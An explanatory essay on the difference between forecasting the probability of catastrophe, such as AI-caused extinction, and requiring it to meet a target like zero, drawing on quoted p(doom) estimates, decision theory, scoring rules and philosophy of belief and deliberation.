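# Target probabilities of catastrophe: requiring a level of risk, such as zero, instead of forecasting it

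## What it means to say that the probability of catastrophe should be zero

A target probability is a limit on how likely a harm may be. Hospitals set such limits on infections, and aviation regulators set them on crashes. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a loss of comparable scale and permanence, from any cause. Some people want a limit of zero for human extinction. When they say "the probability should be zero", they are usually giving an opinion about how people ought to behave, but the wording sounds like an opinion about how likely extinction is.

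Suppose a surgeon who replaces hips believes to a degree of 3% that tomorrow's patient will get an infected wound. That degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), is her credence. When she writes 3% on the consent form, she makes a forecast, and her results can be evidence against it. If nine of her next hundred patients get infections, her figure is probably wrong, because a true rate of 3% would produce nine or more infections in a hundred operations only about three times in a thousand. The hospital, meanwhile, requires a rate of 1% or less. This requirement is a target probability. It is not a prediction about tomorrow's patient, so the surgeon's forecast of 3% does not refute it. The hospital has a reason to change something because the forecast is higher than the target.

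Suppose the hospital could change its antibiotic routine. The surgeon expects a 3% chance of harm under the present routine and 0.8% under a stricter one. These are policy-conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of the harm if the hospital takes a given course of action. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital will switch, her overall forecast is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 1.9%, which is not the risk under either routine. The target applies to the choice between the routines. Let C be the harm, *a* the course of action and *t* the target. The forecast is then P(C), and the requirement is to choose some *a* for which P(C | *a*) ≤ *t*. People who demand zero risk set *t* to 0.

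### The numbers people quote

Much of the recent debate is about artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it may kill everyone before the decade is over. The Indian Express reported in *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported him and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Researchers call such a figure p(doom).

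The stated figures vary widely. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once put the probability of extinction at about 2%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

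Scribner notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some of these people, and to others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Unlike the surgeon's figure, none of theirs rests on a record of past cases. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on international relations theory, accepts the percentages provided that readers treat them as credences, or degrees of subjective confidence, and not as lottery odds.

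Some of the starkest warnings are conditional on policy. Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, holds that everyone will most likely die if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. A person can agree with Soares and still give a low overall forecast, because she expects governments to stop anyone from building such AI or engineers to find better techniques. One commenter in the online discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* expected repeated trouble from people quoting someone's answer to the conditional question as a forecast of where the world is heading.

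### Four readings of "zero"

Someone who says that the probability of extinction is or should be zero may be making a prediction, expressing a wish, making a demand on those who create the risk, or declining to talk about odds at all. An objection that defeats one of these may not apply to the others.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was making a forecast when he said in September 2026 that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and put the chance at "0%", in an interview that CBS News published as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He gave a number and a date, and did not ask anyone to do anything. Events could prove him wrong, but nobody would be left to confirm it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes the same complaint about extinction forecasts in general. The psychologist Philip Tetlock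 taught forecasters to define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, but waiting is no use for testing a forecast of extinction.

So we have to rely on evidence that arrives before the deadline, but evidence cannot change a probability of exactly zero. By Bayes' rule, the credence in C after some evidence E is P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E). If P(C) starts at 0, it stays at 0 whatever we discover about AI, short of something the believer had thought impossible. Perhaps Huang meant only that the chance is too small to bother about. Others who think extinction unlikely are more careful. In his conversation with Shapira in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi calls it "very unlikely" but would not say that it cannot happen. Harford also reports on a project of Tetlock's in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion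 people by 2030, a lesser disaster than extinction, at less than 0.5% but not at zero.

The best-known argument for a zero forecast is that humanity has never died out. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites this base rate of zero and concedes that the past is only mild comfort. It is even less comfort than that, because anyone alive to check will find that their own species has never gone extinct, whether the past dangers were small or enormous.

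Huang's and Hubinger's forecasts also cover different periods. Huang was answering Coxon, who had spoken of the end of the decade, while Hubinger's figure covers the ten years to 2036. A 0% chance by 2030 is consistent with a 10% chance by 2036 if the danger comes after 2030. The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) obscured this difference by applying Hubinger's estimate to "this decade". In July, Huang had made a broader claim, telling Axios (2026) that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", without giving a date.

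As a wish, "the probability should be zero" means that it would be good if nothing threatened humanity. Hardly anyone disagrees, and no fact about the present danger counts against it. But fulfilling the wish could mean giving up the technology, and people who would like the risk to vanish may still prefer to accept some risk instead. Smith suggests that the hope of immortality is one motive for building something that might kill everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI.

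Much public language is stronger than a wish but weaker than a demand. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Here "should" ranks the problem among others, without setting a required level of risk or obliging anyone in particular to act. Vardi could therefore sign the statement, as he did, and consistently think extinction very unlikely.

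A demand is an instruction to act or to stop. The title of an article in the magazine Current Affairs, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, is a clear example. It applies to any maker who believes their product could kill everyone, at any date. It contains no number, but "could" covers any chance above zero, so in effect the permitted level is zero. The demand still applies if Huang's forecast about 2030 is right. It also applies if Hubinger is right, in which case his own employer is breaking it. A high forecast is evidence that people are failing to meet the demand, but it can't show that they ought not to meet it.

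There are other possible objections to requiring zero risk. The requirement may be impossible to meet, though Sweden's road-safety policy, Vision Zero, aims for no deaths on roads where people still die. The sacrifices needed to meet it may outweigh the benefits. It may also be imposed on the wrong party. Anthropic this year dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would then dominate the industry, according to the AFP report in Prothom Alo, *Doomsday tech*. That is an objection to one company stopping alone, and it leaves open whether everyone should stop together.

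Legislators made demands too. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Khanna (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and airplanes, with certification before release and criminal penalties for companies that skip it. He also credited the 10% figure to the researcher who had resigned, when it was Hubinger's, and omitted its ten-year window. A ban forbids an act outright, so it needs no target probability. But an official certifying a system has to decide how safe it must be, which requires a target probability or an equivalent standard, and Khanna doesn't propose one.

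The word "prevent" also leaves the acceptable probability unspecified. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice for the view that AI will probably kill everyone, would rather people ask one another which minimum policy would prevent extinction than exchange estimates of p(doom). In the discussion of his proposal, one commenter asked whether a policy that "prevents" extinction leaves a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of it. Another suggested a nonzero target, no higher than roughly the background risk of nuclear war.

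Huang himself combines a demand with a forecast. The Hindustan Times article *'0 per cent chance'* quotes him as saying that Nvidia "would never ever, and never should, ship products before they're ready". With "would never", he predicts what the company will do, and with "never should", he holds it to a standard. If Nvidia did ship a product before it was ready, the prediction would be false but the standard would still apply.

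On the remaining reading, "it should be zero" is a refusal to give a number, and the speaker means that haggling over percentages of this kind is improper or pointless. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the most careful case for not giving numbers, though it does not mention a target. It argues that no validated model or method supports the estimates, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a bare guess does not provide one. The essay gives the example of two people who announce an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, and says that anyone sensible would ask for their evidence before acting.

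Refusing to give a probability is not a forecast of zero, though it is easily mistaken for one. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind calls the estimates "just guessing" and will not offer one, yet insists that the risk is "not zero". The computing professor Hussein Abbass told AFP that the percentages are "absolutely unscientific" and in the same interview urged governments to regulate. Some refusals exclude more than others. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* transcribes a 2023 exchange in which Hinton, pressed for a number, laughed and said that it lay between "naught percent and 100 percent", which rules out nothing. By 2025 he was telling an interviewer, in remarks that Fortune reported, that the chance of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, an enormous range that nonetheless excludes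 zero.

The case for refusing to estimate the probability would be weaker if a method earned trust on smaller disasters, which do happen and so allow forecasts to be scored. Harford sees this as an advantage of Tetlock's new project. Another objection is that those who refuse still have to decide what to do. A government that spends nothing on a danger has treated it as remote, whether or not anyone wrote a figure down. The essay against the estimates comes close to granting this when it remarks that governments must prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasion, a ranking that was also made without a validated model.

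### Is it wrong to state a forecast?

Besides giving a forecast, Huang said, "Scaring people is unnecessary. It is irresponsible." "Irresponsible" is a moral judgement on the act of speaking. It could be fair to a forecaster whose number was right, if she spread panic for no purpose, and it could be unfair to someone who honestly gave a wrong number. Huang also complained that the warnings were "not grounded in science". That complaint is about evidence, so it would fail if the evidence were good. It applies equally to his own 0%, because no tested method yields that number either.

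Ibrahim, by contrast, thinks it would be irresponsible to stop talking about existential risks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the warnings "responsible", according to Financial Express. Each side also suspects the other's motives. Huang thinks that those who warn have ulterior reasons, as Hong (2026) relates in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. Some observers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing by a company preparing to go public. CBS News noted that demand for AI chips has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world. The motives may well be mixed on every side, but they aren't evidence of how likely extinction is.

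Huang's moral charge depends heavily on his forecast. If the chance really is zero, a warning can only frighten people. If it is even 1%, it is hard to see why silence would be responsible, and Huang would have to show that the alarm does more harm than the precautions it prompts could prevent. Moral pressure could in principle also push estimates up, if people who think the danger is grave come to treat a low estimate as a moral failing.

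The surgeon is under similar pressure. Her hospital requires a risk of 1%, and it needs her honest estimate of 3% to know that it is falling short. But she knows the hospital wants to see 1% on the form. Requiring the probability of extinction to be zero raises two questions. The first is whether the requirement makes sense, since a probability is supposed to follow the evidence. The second is whether people who impose it can still trust the forecasts they need to judge how far they are from meeting it.

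## Whether a desired value can coherently be given to a probability

A demand that a probability be zero can be about what people do or about what they believe. Only a demand about belief can fairly be criticized for telling people to ignore the evidence. Philosophers have a standard example that illustrates the difference.

### The shopping list and the detective

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word. Suppose both include butter, but the basket contains margarine. The shopper should exchange the margarine for butter, whereas the detective should correct his list. In the shopper's case, Anscombe wrote, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". Philosophers now say that the two lists differ in direction of fit.

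The surgeon's forecast of 3% is supposed to match the facts, like the detective's list, while the hospital's requirement of 1% is a target to be met, like the shopping list. A surgeon who writes 1% on the consent form because the hospital wants it is like a detective who copies the shopping list instead of recording what the shopper buys.

An engineer who says "I will build a bridge that never kills anyone" may be predicting her own success or stating an intention. According to Michael Thompson's article on Anscombe in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), Anscombe's test is whether the question "Why?" applies to the statement in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The engineer was expressing an intention if she replies that people's lives will depend on the bridge, and making a prediction if she replies that her bridges have all stood up so far.

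The metaphor of fit has proved hard to turn into a definition. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed, roughly, that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception that contradicts it, while a desire tends to survive and make the person act. Sobel and Copp (2001) reply with counterexamples in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. Fred sees enormous black clouds coming and admits that it looks like rain, but is still sure that it won't rain. Sue wants a football team to win, but only until it starts losing. Institutions can behave like Sue, as when a regulator raises the permitted accident rate whenever the industry exceeds it, so that the supposed limit only records the accidents that happen.

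Sobel and Copp accept that different standards apply to beliefs and desires, and the distinction between forecasts and targets requires only that difference. People ought to revise a forecast that does not fit the evidence, and change what they are doing when it does not fit the target. These standards differ even though some people follow neither.

The comparison with shopping is limited because a probability, unlike the contents of a basket, can't be observed directly. The hospital has to learn its risk from the surgeon's estimate or by counting infections. With human extinction there is nothing to count, so the only way to check whether the target has been met is to use an estimate, which corresponds to the detective's list.

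### Choosing a credence because it is welcome

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.1 in some disaster, but a forecaster reports 0 because she can't bear the thought of it. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If she reports 0, she has a 10% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, so her expected score is 0.10. If she reported 0.1, her expected score would be 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

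In general, if the evidence supports *p* and she reports *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². She can do nothing about the first term. The second term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so by her own lights she can only lose by moving her report towards the number she would like. (This assumes that her report has no effect on whether the disaster happens.)

A difference of 0.01 is small, and nine times out of ten the wishful forecaster gets the better score, a perfect 0 against 0.01. When disasters are rare, people who report zero can look like excellent forecasters for a long time.

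The logarithmic score is much harsher. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Reporting 0.1 has an expected penalty of about 0.33. Reporting 0 has an infinite expected penalty, because there is a 10% chance that the disaster happens, and the penalty would then be infinite. The two scores reflect different judgements about how bad a mistaken zero is, but the best report under both is 0.1.

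We can make a similar argument with bets. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) treats credences as betting prices. Someone with a credence of exactly zero in a disaster should be willing to give away a ticket that obliges her to pay £10 if the disaster happens. She might lose £10 and can't gain anything. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but the example still shows that a credence of zero wrongly gives no weight to a possible loss.

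### Can a credence of zero ever be right?

Statisticians call the advice to avoid credences of 0 and 1 Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The main reason for the rule is that evidence of positive probability can't raise a credence of zero, which was also the objection to Huang's 0%. If the evidence has probability zero, the usual formula for updating divides by zero and gives no answer.

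Evidence can't bring an open-minded person's credence in a disaster down to zero. A credence of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the disaster isn't coming as if it is would lower the odds to 1 to 90, and a second such finding would lower them to 1 to 900. Further findings would keep lowering the odds, but they would never reach zero. Yudkowsky's essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) compares this to infinity, which nobody can reach by counting.

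Philosophers discuss a stronger principle called regularity, under which a rational person gives zero credence only to what is impossible. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), David Lewis made regularity a condition of being reasonable. He wrote that someone who broke it and then learned by Bayes' rule would "stubbornly refuse to believe" some things whatever the evidence.

Regularity has serious critics. Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, points out that it seems rational to be completely certain that you exist, although you might not have existed. He also discusses an infinitely fine dart that lands at random on a board. Because the dart is equally likely to hit any of infinitely many points, the probability of each has to be zero, even though the dart will hit one of them.

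Lewis's solution was to use infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Easwaran, in *Regularity and hyperreal credences* (2014), argues that this solution rests on mistakes. Hájek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012), rejects each of the usual defences of regularity and argues that the principle conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action. Tang adds that the argument from stubbornness depends on how one defines conditional probability. If conditional probabilities are basic, and not ratios of other probabilities, evidence can overturn even complete certainty.

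These examples don't justify giving human extinction a credence of zero. The dart example requires infinitely many equally likely outcomes, and you can hardly be wrong about your own existence. Whether humanity will survive the century is an ordinary empirical question, and people often get such questions wrong.

The objection in *Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) is more relevant because it is about people with limited minds. There are too many coherent hypotheses, including that you are a brain in a vat, for anyone to give each one a positive probability. Greco thinks that we first build a small model of the situation, leaving most possibilities out, and then calculate. If he is right, a calculated probability of zero often means that the analyst left something out. An engineer who hasn't thought of a way for the reactor to fail will get a probability of zero for that failure, but this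 is no evidence that the reactor can't fail that way.

Replacing zero with a tiny number may not help much. Pruss (2021) observes that a credence above zero is not nearly enough to let us confirm a hypothesis. If someone's credence is one in 10³⁰, evidence that is a million times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises it only to about one in 10²⁴. She has obeyed Cromwell's rule, but in practice she is almost as hard to persuade as someone whose credence is zero.

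### A limit on what people may do

The hospital used the coherent form of the demand. It restricts people's options but not their credences, so they may choose only a course of action *a* for which P(C | *a*) ≤ *t*.

Engineers and economists have used rules of this kind since the 1950s. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presents a method for planning under uncertainty and illustrates it with an industrial example. *Deterministic Solutions for a Class of Chance-Constrained Programming Problems* gives a general form of the problem. The planner chooses the decision *x* that maximizes some benefit Z(*x*) while keeping the probability of staying within bounds at or above α. If *t* is the target probability of catastrophe, α is 1 − *t*. A target of 0.02 therefore means choosing the most beneficial policy among those with at least a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

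Suppose a government has to decide what to do about research on a dangerous virus. It could leave the research open to anyone, license a few laboratories, or ban it. The ban still carries some risk, because somebody might break it. The figures below are invented and cover the next fifty years.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe under it | Probability that the government adopts it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
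| Open research | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Licensing | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Ban | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The overall forecast is the sum of the last column, 0.117. With a target of 0.02, the ban is the only option the government may choose. A campaigner for the ban can consistently say that the risk must be no more than 2% and that it is 11.7%, because she expects the government to do the wrong thing.

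Her forecast should fall as the ban becomes more likely. If she believes there is a 90% chance of a ban and a 10% chance of open research, her forecast is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, which is still above the target. It reaches 0.01 only when she is certain that the government will impose the ban and keep it.

It also matters that the limit applies to the policy rather than to the overall forecast. If a ban had a 96% probability and open research 4%, the overall forecast would be 1.76%, and someone could claim that the country had met its target. But open research would still carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the government should still not choose it.

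In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a large enough benefit can justify a higher risk, but no benefit can justify exceeding the limit. Suppose that open research would produce the most vaccines and the ban the fewest. Under a limit of 0.05 the government should choose licensing, and under a limit of 0.02 it should choose the ban, however many vaccines are lost. If it thinks that the ban would sacrifice too many vaccines, it has a reason to set a different limit, but it can't keep the limit and make exceptions case by case.

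If the limit is zero, none of the three policies meets it, and the government has to find a fourth option or admit that it can't comply. The demand is still coherent, because a demand can make sense even when no available option satisfies it. A zero limit may be impossible to meet in nearly every case, and imposing one raises moral difficulties, but neither objection shows that someone who sets one is confusing a wish with a probability.

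### Why "prevent" needs a number

Yudkowsky's first complaint about p(doom) is that people should state the probability of doom given some action, and a limit on risk takes that form. He proposes asking instead for the minimum policy that would "prevent extinction", but this question doesn't specify the permitted probability of extinction, which is why a commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* asked him to choose between 50%, 10%, 1% and 0%.

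We can ask the same question about the virus, taking the minimum policy to be the least restrictive one that works. If "prevent" means reducing the risk to 50%, the minimum policy is open research. At 10% it is licensing, at 1% it is the ban, and at 0% no policy qualifies. So four people could agree on every figure in the table and still give Yudkowsky four different answers if each had a different target in mind.

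Another participant found this sort of question pedantic. They argued that someone who is told to replace a hinge to fix a door doesn't object that the new hinge has only a certain probability of working. The aim, they said, is to understand what causes the problem, and talking about probabilities distracts from that. A third participant replied that fixing doors is far easier than predicting the future, and imagined asking in 1875 or 1920 which policy would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

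The comment about the door is right that a bare number explains very little. Someone who knows how a ban would stop an outbreak knows more than someone who has only been told "0.01". But we don't need probabilities for hinges because a new hinge nearly always works, and we can replace it if it doesn't. A policy against catastrophe may leave a substantial risk, and there might be no second attempt, so someone has to say how much risk is acceptable.

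People's guesses about what Yudkowsky meant varied widely. One commenter remembered him saying that he would accept any solution with a chance of doom of 50% or less, but could not find the source. Few readers would guess that a policy could "prevent" extinction and still leave a 50% chance of it.

Some participants preferred to set the target by comparison, such as with the background risk of nuclear war, rather than as a number. Another suggestion was that a policy would be enough if preventing extinction from AI were no longer civilisation's top priority. But AI could come to meet either standard just because something else had got worse. If the risk of nuclear war doubled, the permitted risk from AI would double too, which is surely the wrong response to a more dangerous world.

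The number also needs a time period. A risk of 1% a century is far lower than a risk of 1% a year, which adds up to about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Whose probability?

Even "no more than 2% in fifty years" is incomplete, because "probability" has several meanings. The article on probability in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person's assessment of which football team will win, the support that some statements give to another, and the physical chance that an atom will decay in the next minute. The limit could apply to the physical chance of catastrophe, to the credences of some group of experts, or to the evidential probability (how strongly the available evidence supports the prediction of a catastrophe).

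Physical chance seems the natural choice because it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, but it changes over time, so a limit on it has to specify a time, presumably the time of the decision. Lewis describes someone finding his way through a labyrinth by tossing coins. At 11:00 he has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 he has strayed and the chance is 26%, by 11:45 it is 78%, and at 11:49 he arrives and it is 100%. A worse problem is that the people making the decision may not know the chance, and then they can't tell whether they are obeying the rule.

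We can at least ask experts for their credences, but experts disagree, as Altman's reported 2% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% show. Those figures are overall forecasts, not estimates for a particular policy, but disagreements about policies can be just as wide. Under a 2% limit, whether a project goes ahead could depend on which expert is asked.

A strong reason to set the limit on evidential probability is that a government can't lower it by appointing more optimistic experts. But no one can measure it directly, and competent people can reach different figures from the same evidence. It is probably best to make evidential probability the standard and treat the experts' credences as fallible measurements of it. Wide disagreement among those credences is a reason to be careful about claiming to have met the target.

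Lewis also explains how credence relates to chance. If you know the chance of something, and have no special information about how it turned out, your credence should equal the chance. If you don't know the chance, your credence should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how strongly you believe in each. In his example you believe to degree 27% that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, to degree 22% that the chance is 35%, and to degree 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be 62%. But the chance isn't 62% on any of the three hypotheses, so a rule that limited your credence would limit a number you are sure is not the physical chance.

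Suppose astronomers estimate a 3% probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and governments have set a limit of 1%. The asteroid's path is more or less fixed already, so the physical chance of a collision is close to either 0 or 1, and the 3% reflects what the astronomers don't know. The governments could send a spacecraft to change the asteroid's path, or they could pay for better telescopes, which would change only the estimate.

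There is nothing dishonest about buying telescopes, and the new measurements would very probably rule out a collision. The estimate would then drop below 1% without any change in the asteroid's path. But there is a 3% chance that the measurements would show a collision to be certain. If they settle the matter, the expected estimate afterwards is 0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.03, the same as before. Astronomers can't rely on a fair investigation to lower their estimate, because if they expected it to, they should have lowered the estimate already.

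An unfair investigation can produce the desired probability. The governments could stop measuring when the estimate happened to fall below 1%, or consult only the astronomers who had been optimistic from the start. The reported probability would then meet the limit without any change in the asteroid's course. Officials who have to answer for the figure may be tempted to investigate in this way.

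## Forecasts of outcomes that depend on our own choices and statements

An asteroid keeps to its path whatever probability of impact astronomers publish, unless someone deflects it. But a catastrophe that people cause happens only if they do certain things. If a minister deciding whether to ban research on the dangerous virus asks her adviser how likely a catastrophe is, he could fairly answer that it depends on what she decides. She is forecasting the results of her own choice, so if her forecast and her actions don't match, she can change either one.

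Usually only part of a risk depends on what people choose. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that in 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and concluded that it would not. Suppose they had found a 10% chance of ignition when there was a 50% chance that someone would set off such a bomb. The overall risk would have been 5%. Announcing the result could not have changed the physics behind the 10%, but it might have lowered the 50% by persuading governments not to set off the bomb.

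### The charge of fatalism

Nielsen thinks forecasts of doom hide how much the outcome depends on our choices. In an earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he calls a "probability of doom" a badly misleading idea, because some of the choices open to humanity make doom almost inevitable and others make it extremely unlikely. The term began to frustrate him when he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own work didn't affect the number. He grew up worrying about the hole in the ozone layer, a problem that an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, has since largely solved. *Which Future?* adds that technology does not follow a fixed course. There are so many possible technologies that we will only ever build a tiny fraction of them, so it matters which ideas and institutions guide the search for new ones.

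A critic of p(doom) made a similar point in an online forum by asking readers how likely they were to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. An onlooker might sensibly estimate that probability, but readers would do better to ask themselves whether they want to say it.

The usual reply is that a forecast can include the choices people will probably make. You can predict that you almost certainly won't say "Zimbabwe", because you are alone and have no reason to speak. In wartime people ask whether their side will win, and in an epidemic they ask whether the hospitals will cope, though both outcomes depend heavily on decisions not yet made. The forecast of 11.7% for the virus included such decisions, so it doesn't imply that policy makes no difference.

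This reply shows that a single forecast makes sense, but listeners may still misunderstand it. Suppose two experts, Ben and Clara, both put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Ben thinks the risk is 5% whatever governments do. Clara thinks it is 50% if they do nothing and zero if they act, and she is 90% confident that they will act (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0% = 5%). Her forecast is low only because she expects governments to take the danger seriously. If they hear "5%" and do nothing, the risk by her own estimate is 50%.

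People on the forum also disagreed about whether one person's choices affect the risk enough to matter. One participant guessed that the difference between their own best and worst conduct would change the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. A single number is good enough for someone in that position, but not for a head of state or the head of an AI company. A person who thinks her own protest makes no difference may also be one of millions who think the same, and their combined actions could make a large difference.

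### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers go further than Nielsen and argue that a person who is still deciding should not assign any probabilities to her options. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) supports it with an argument about bets.

Suppose Maria is choosing between walking to work and driving, and would rather walk. Someone offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she walks. She should be willing to pay any price below £10, because she can buy the ticket, walk, and make a profit. Normally, the most that someone will pay for such a ticket shows how confident she is of winning, and a price of £10 means certainty. If that holds here, Maria is already certain that she will walk, so driving is not a real possibility for her and she has nothing left to decide. The same goes for anyone who prefers one option to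 another, so the principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi avoids this result by not assigning probabilities to the options a person is choosing between. He thinks such probabilities are useless to the person deliberating, though not contradictory.

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* challenges this argument. Applied to Maria, the objection is that she may suspect she will end up driving, and would then hesitate to pay £9.99 for the ticket, even though buying it and walking would leave her a penny better off. Levi replies that if choosing to walk might not result in her walking, then walking is not fully an option for her. This reply saves Levi's argument but makes it apply to fewer cases. Governments deliberate for months, ministers resign, and a parliament that wants a ban may fail to pass one, so those involved have good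 reason to ask how likely they are to carry out their plans.

Other critics have looked for uses for these probabilities. In a 2002 reply to Levi, James Joyce defended them as part of causal decision theory, under which people judge an option by what it would cause. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a weapon, and its rival has good spies. The rival is more likely to be building one already if it has reason to expect the government to build one. The government's estimate of its own future behaviour is therefore evidence about the rival.

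In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek, the critic of regularity, rejects many of the main arguments for Levi's thesis. The philosopher Katia Vavova summarises him as arguing that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences. One conflict concerns conditional probability, because the usual formula, P(C | *a*) = P(C and *a*) / P(*a*), has no value if P(*a*) has none.

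This isn't a serious problem for target probabilities, because dividing by P(*a*) isn't the only way to work out the risk of a policy. The minister's figure of 1% under a ban comes from studying how bans work, which doesn't require knowing how likely she is to impose one. So a limit on the risk of each policy makes sense whether or not Levi is right. If he is, the minister has no overall forecast of her own while she deliberates, but her adviser can still have one because he isn't the person choosing.

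*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that outsiders will not always be able to predict a person's free choice, even if they have full information about her and her situation and she leaves nothing to chance. A prediction can fail, for example, because she hears it and does the opposite.

Berislav Marušić's *Evidence and Agency* (2015) discusses decisions that people will probably fail to carry out. Suppose a smoker resolves to quit, knowing that nine out of ten people who try start smoking again. If she expects to fail, her resolution seems insincere, but if she expects to succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence. Marušić thinks she may rationally believe she will succeed, because quitting is up to her and she has good reasons to do it. Like Anscombe's shopper, she settles the question by deciding what to do, not by looking at other smokers' relapse rate. Her insurer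 isn't making the decision, so it should still put her chance of success at 10%.

On this view, a leader can say "We will not let this happen" and be both sincere and rational. But Marušić's argument covers only what is up to the speaker, and the survival of humanity is not up to any one government. The leader also still needs to plan for failure, just as the smoker would be foolish to cancel her medical check-ups, however firmly she has resolved to quit.

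### When confidence helps

William James thought a belief could be wise because it helps make itself true. In an 1882 essay, he imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. The climber may well make it if he trusts himself, but he will fall if he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling. James concluded, "Wisdom is clearly to believe what one desires." *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015) quotes this line before testing the idea.

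Suppose the climber's chance of landing the leap safely is 0.4 + 0.4*p*, where *p* is his confidence that he will. His chance is 40% if he has no confidence and 80% if he is certain. His confidence is accurate only at about 67%, because 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.67 is about 0.67. Certainty would be inaccurate, but it would give him a better chance of surviving.

Tenney and colleagues first asked when people think optimism is a good idea. Eighty participants read about characters such as Jane, who was investing in a new business, and learned each character's true chance of success. When a character had important decisions to make, participants wanted her to estimate her chances accurately. The estimates they wanted her to have averaged 1.85 percentage points above the truth, a difference that could easily be noise. When she needed motivation to work hard, they wanted her to overestimate her chances by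 about 8 points.

The next experiments tested whether optimism improves performance. In one, 102 people guessed the ages of strangers in photographs. After a practice round, the researchers randomly told each person that they would probably get either 70% or 30% right on the real test. Those told 70% then expected to get 66% right, and those told 30% expected 44%, but the feedback had little effect on their scores. Another 48 people, offered a prize for accuracy, predicted how the two groups would score. The researchers repeated the experiment with a mathematics test and with puzzles from the *Where's Waldo?* books, in which readers search for a man in a crowded picture.

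| Task | Score of the optimistic group | Score of the pessimistic group | Difference | Difference that observers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages (102 people) | 42.7% | 39.4% | 3.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics (203 people) | 45.3% | 44.0% | 1.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Finding Waldo (310 people) | 5.57 of 12 | 5.29 of 12 | 0.28 | 2.06 |

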